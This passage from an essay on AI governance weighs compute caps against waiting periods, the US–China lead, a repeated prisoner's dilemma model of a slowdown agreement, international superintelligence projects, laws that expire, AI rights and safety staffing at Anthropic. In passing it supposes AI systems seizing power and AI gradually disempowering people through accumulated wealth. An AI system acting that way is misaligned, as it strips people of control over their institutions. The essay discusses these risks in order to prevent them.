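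The choice between a cap and a waiting period also affects the balance of power. Under a common cap, the leader stops at the limit and the others catch up. A common waiting period slows every company and leaves the gap between the leader and the rest roughly unchanged. Somebody who fears a single dominant company should therefore prefer the cap, as long as the companies that reach it keep to the agreement.

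### How much of a lead slowing would cost

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that slowing would shrink the lead by less than this implies, because Chinese progress depends partly on the leaders' progress. Chinese developers distill American models, reuse proven methods, and buy datasets cheaply a few months after the leaders did. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from.

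Limiting American computing power would shorten the country's lead, though perhaps by less than people expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose a little over three months, not counting the effect of rivals copying their work.

Holding a model back gives testers more time to find out whether it is misaligned, but it also prolongs the period when a few people inside the company can use the best model and the public and the courts cannot. That exclusive access could help a small group seize power. Giving vetted outsiders early access would reduce the conflict, and evaluators need that access anyway.

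Even a large lead might not persuade governments to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If the target is always a bigger lead, governments will always have a reason to postpone the slowdown.

An agreement with China would not depend on a lead. Forethought argues that neither government wants an economy that doubles every six months, and that each would probably discover the other's cheating, so the contest would be a prisoner's dilemma played many times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs show why this matters: 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a country that races alone. Let p be the chance that the contest continues to another round, and suppose that one breach ends cooperation for good:

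- holding back is worth 3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p);
- racing is worth 4 + 2p + 2p² + … = 4 + 2p/(1 − p).

Holding back is better when p is above one half. In a slow takeoff, a country that cheats for three months gains little and then faces a rival that races too, so p is high. If three months could decide everything, p would be low and the agreement would probably fail. Governments therefore need to sign the agreement before progress becomes very fast. The incident hotline that the White House announced with China in September, which Amodei welcomed, is a small start.

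Physical limits would be easier to enforce than limits on software. Forethought suggests agreements to cap the number of chips or power stations built each year, which inspectors can count. These caps would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion, but they would slow the growth of factories and robot armies, so they would help more with later risks than with those at the arrival of transformative AI.

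### One careful leader or many checks

A large lead gives a leader more time for safety work but concentrates power. Forethought suggests ways to use that time well, such as not merging different companies' chips once an intelligence explosion has begun. Merging them could roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. Forethought also wants any single leader to divide power among several domestic companies or to be a coalition of democracies.

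Spreading power more widely gives more countries a way to resist coercion. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan play essential roles in the chip industry, so they could bargain with the United States during an intelligence explosion. Forethought wants allies to build more data centres and more factories for the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is already building factories for less advanced chips in Germany and Japan.

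But slowing down gets harder as more parties have to agree. If each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a slowdown for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent for two parties, 74 per cent for six and 60 per cent for ten. Inspections could improve those odds, and a few countries that control the chip supply could enforce a deal on the rest. Spreading control over chips to a handful of allies therefore seems better than spreading the strongest models to everyone.

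A single international project to build superintelligence would end the race among its members and let one body decide whether to pause. The people running it would also decide whom the superintelligence obeys, and Forethought warns that the project could turn into something like a world government. The best recent precedent is Intelsat, the US-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Including China currently looks extremely unlikely, and a project without China would still face a rival while concentrating power among its members. The project's voting rules therefore matter at least as much as its safety staff.

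### Promises that expire

Early rules can restrain the strongest party before it is too late, but they can also bind everyone to a mistake. To address this, Forethought proposes clauses that end a law or institution unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years. Intelsat began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

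If progress speeds up, it is hard to choose how long a law should last. At ten times today's pace, a 20-year law would cover two centuries' worth of change. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of calculation.

Expiry dates suit agreements on questions that people don't yet understand, such as what rights AI should have, but they work badly for promises to share power. If the United States promised China a share of the benefits for ten years and won the AI race in year nine, it could let the promise lapse a year later. If a ban on claiming asteroids expired and anyone could then claim them, whoever had spent the term building spacecraft would benefit. A rule that kept asteroids unowned until countries agreed on something better would avoid this. So promises that restrain the strongest party should be permanent, or should require its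 rivals' consent to end.

AI rights are one area where a temporary rule can be useful. Forethought suggests that AI systems might have a right to good treatment and a right to own themselves, which would mean companies had to pay them for their work. Paying them could slow an intelligence explosion by making AI labour more expensive, and could give AI systems less reason to seize power because they would have something to lose. But AI systems that earned and saved money could come to own much of the economy, which is one route to gradual disempowerment. A right to good treatment carries less of this risk, so governments could try it first.

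In a paper from the Center for AI Safety, researchers proposed avoiding the question of AI rights by designing AI with no claim to them. In *AI #197*, thezvi argues that removing the traits that would give AI such a claim would damage capability and alignment and set AI systems against people. He thinks anyone who does not want AI that deserves rights should consider not building it.

### People and money

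Anthropic used 6 per cent of its AI research and development computing power on safety between 13 and 20 July 2026, Infobae reports. This included alignment, evaluation and the study of how models work internally. Doubling that share would take about 6 per cent of the computing power used for its other research and development, so the company could do far more safety work without slowing the rest by much. The extra safety work would also need more people. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to work such as security and monitoring, and UA.News reports that more than 100 further employees are moving.

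None of this money or staff is clearly aimed at later risks such as coups, AI rights or the division of space. If only a few dozen people work on the legal status of digital beings, the staff Anthropic is transferring outnumber them. The figures also come from a single company, so they don't show how many people or dollars the whole field has on each side. MacAskill and Trammell's figures for neglectedness are therefore still guesses. A headcount by topic would cost very little compared with the grants it could redirect.

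### If transformative AI is two years away, or ten

In a list published by Forethought, MacAskill proposes six priorities in addition to work against AI takeover and engineered pandemics: preventing autocracy after AGI, governing projects that build superintelligence, deep space governance, giving AI good values, AI rights, and AI tools for reasoning and coordination. He describes these ideas as early-stage and expects many of the specific proposals to turn out misguided or even harmful.

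If transformative AI is two years away, a funder should choose work that a few people can do quickly. A company can rewrite its model's instructions on refusing to help with a coup, and a government can buy military AI from several suppliers. Lawyers could add an expiry date or a clause on other star systems to a treaty already under negotiation. Two years would be too short to build a new academic field or a chip factory.

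With ten years, those slower projects become worthwhile. Researchers could test AI rights in one country before others adopted them. Specialists in space law could settle which private uses of space resources break the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which Forethought says is still unclear. Forecasting tools could build a public track record, though any built on today's models would need rebuilding several times.

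Critch's advice to strengthen industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, depends less on when transformative AI arrives. The danger he describes develops over decades after AI can do most work, so a hospital company founded now could still matter in 2040. Such companies would still be better placed if AI arrived in ten years rather than two, because two years is too short to gain much political influence.

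The arrival date of transformative AI matters more for the career choices that 80,000 Hours advises on than for a donor's next grant. A student who begins a four-year doctorate on AI and constitutional law would finish two years too late if transformative AI arrives in two years, and six years early if it arrives in ten. In the two-year case, the student would probably do more good by joining an audit team now.

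The best time to slow down also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it is two years away, the companies need working inspections and waiting periods almost immediately. If it is ten years away, a long pause in 2027 would use up part of the American lead well before the most dangerous systems existed, while chips kept piling up. Governments could spend those years building the means to stop development, and save most of the delay for when AI starts to do research without people.
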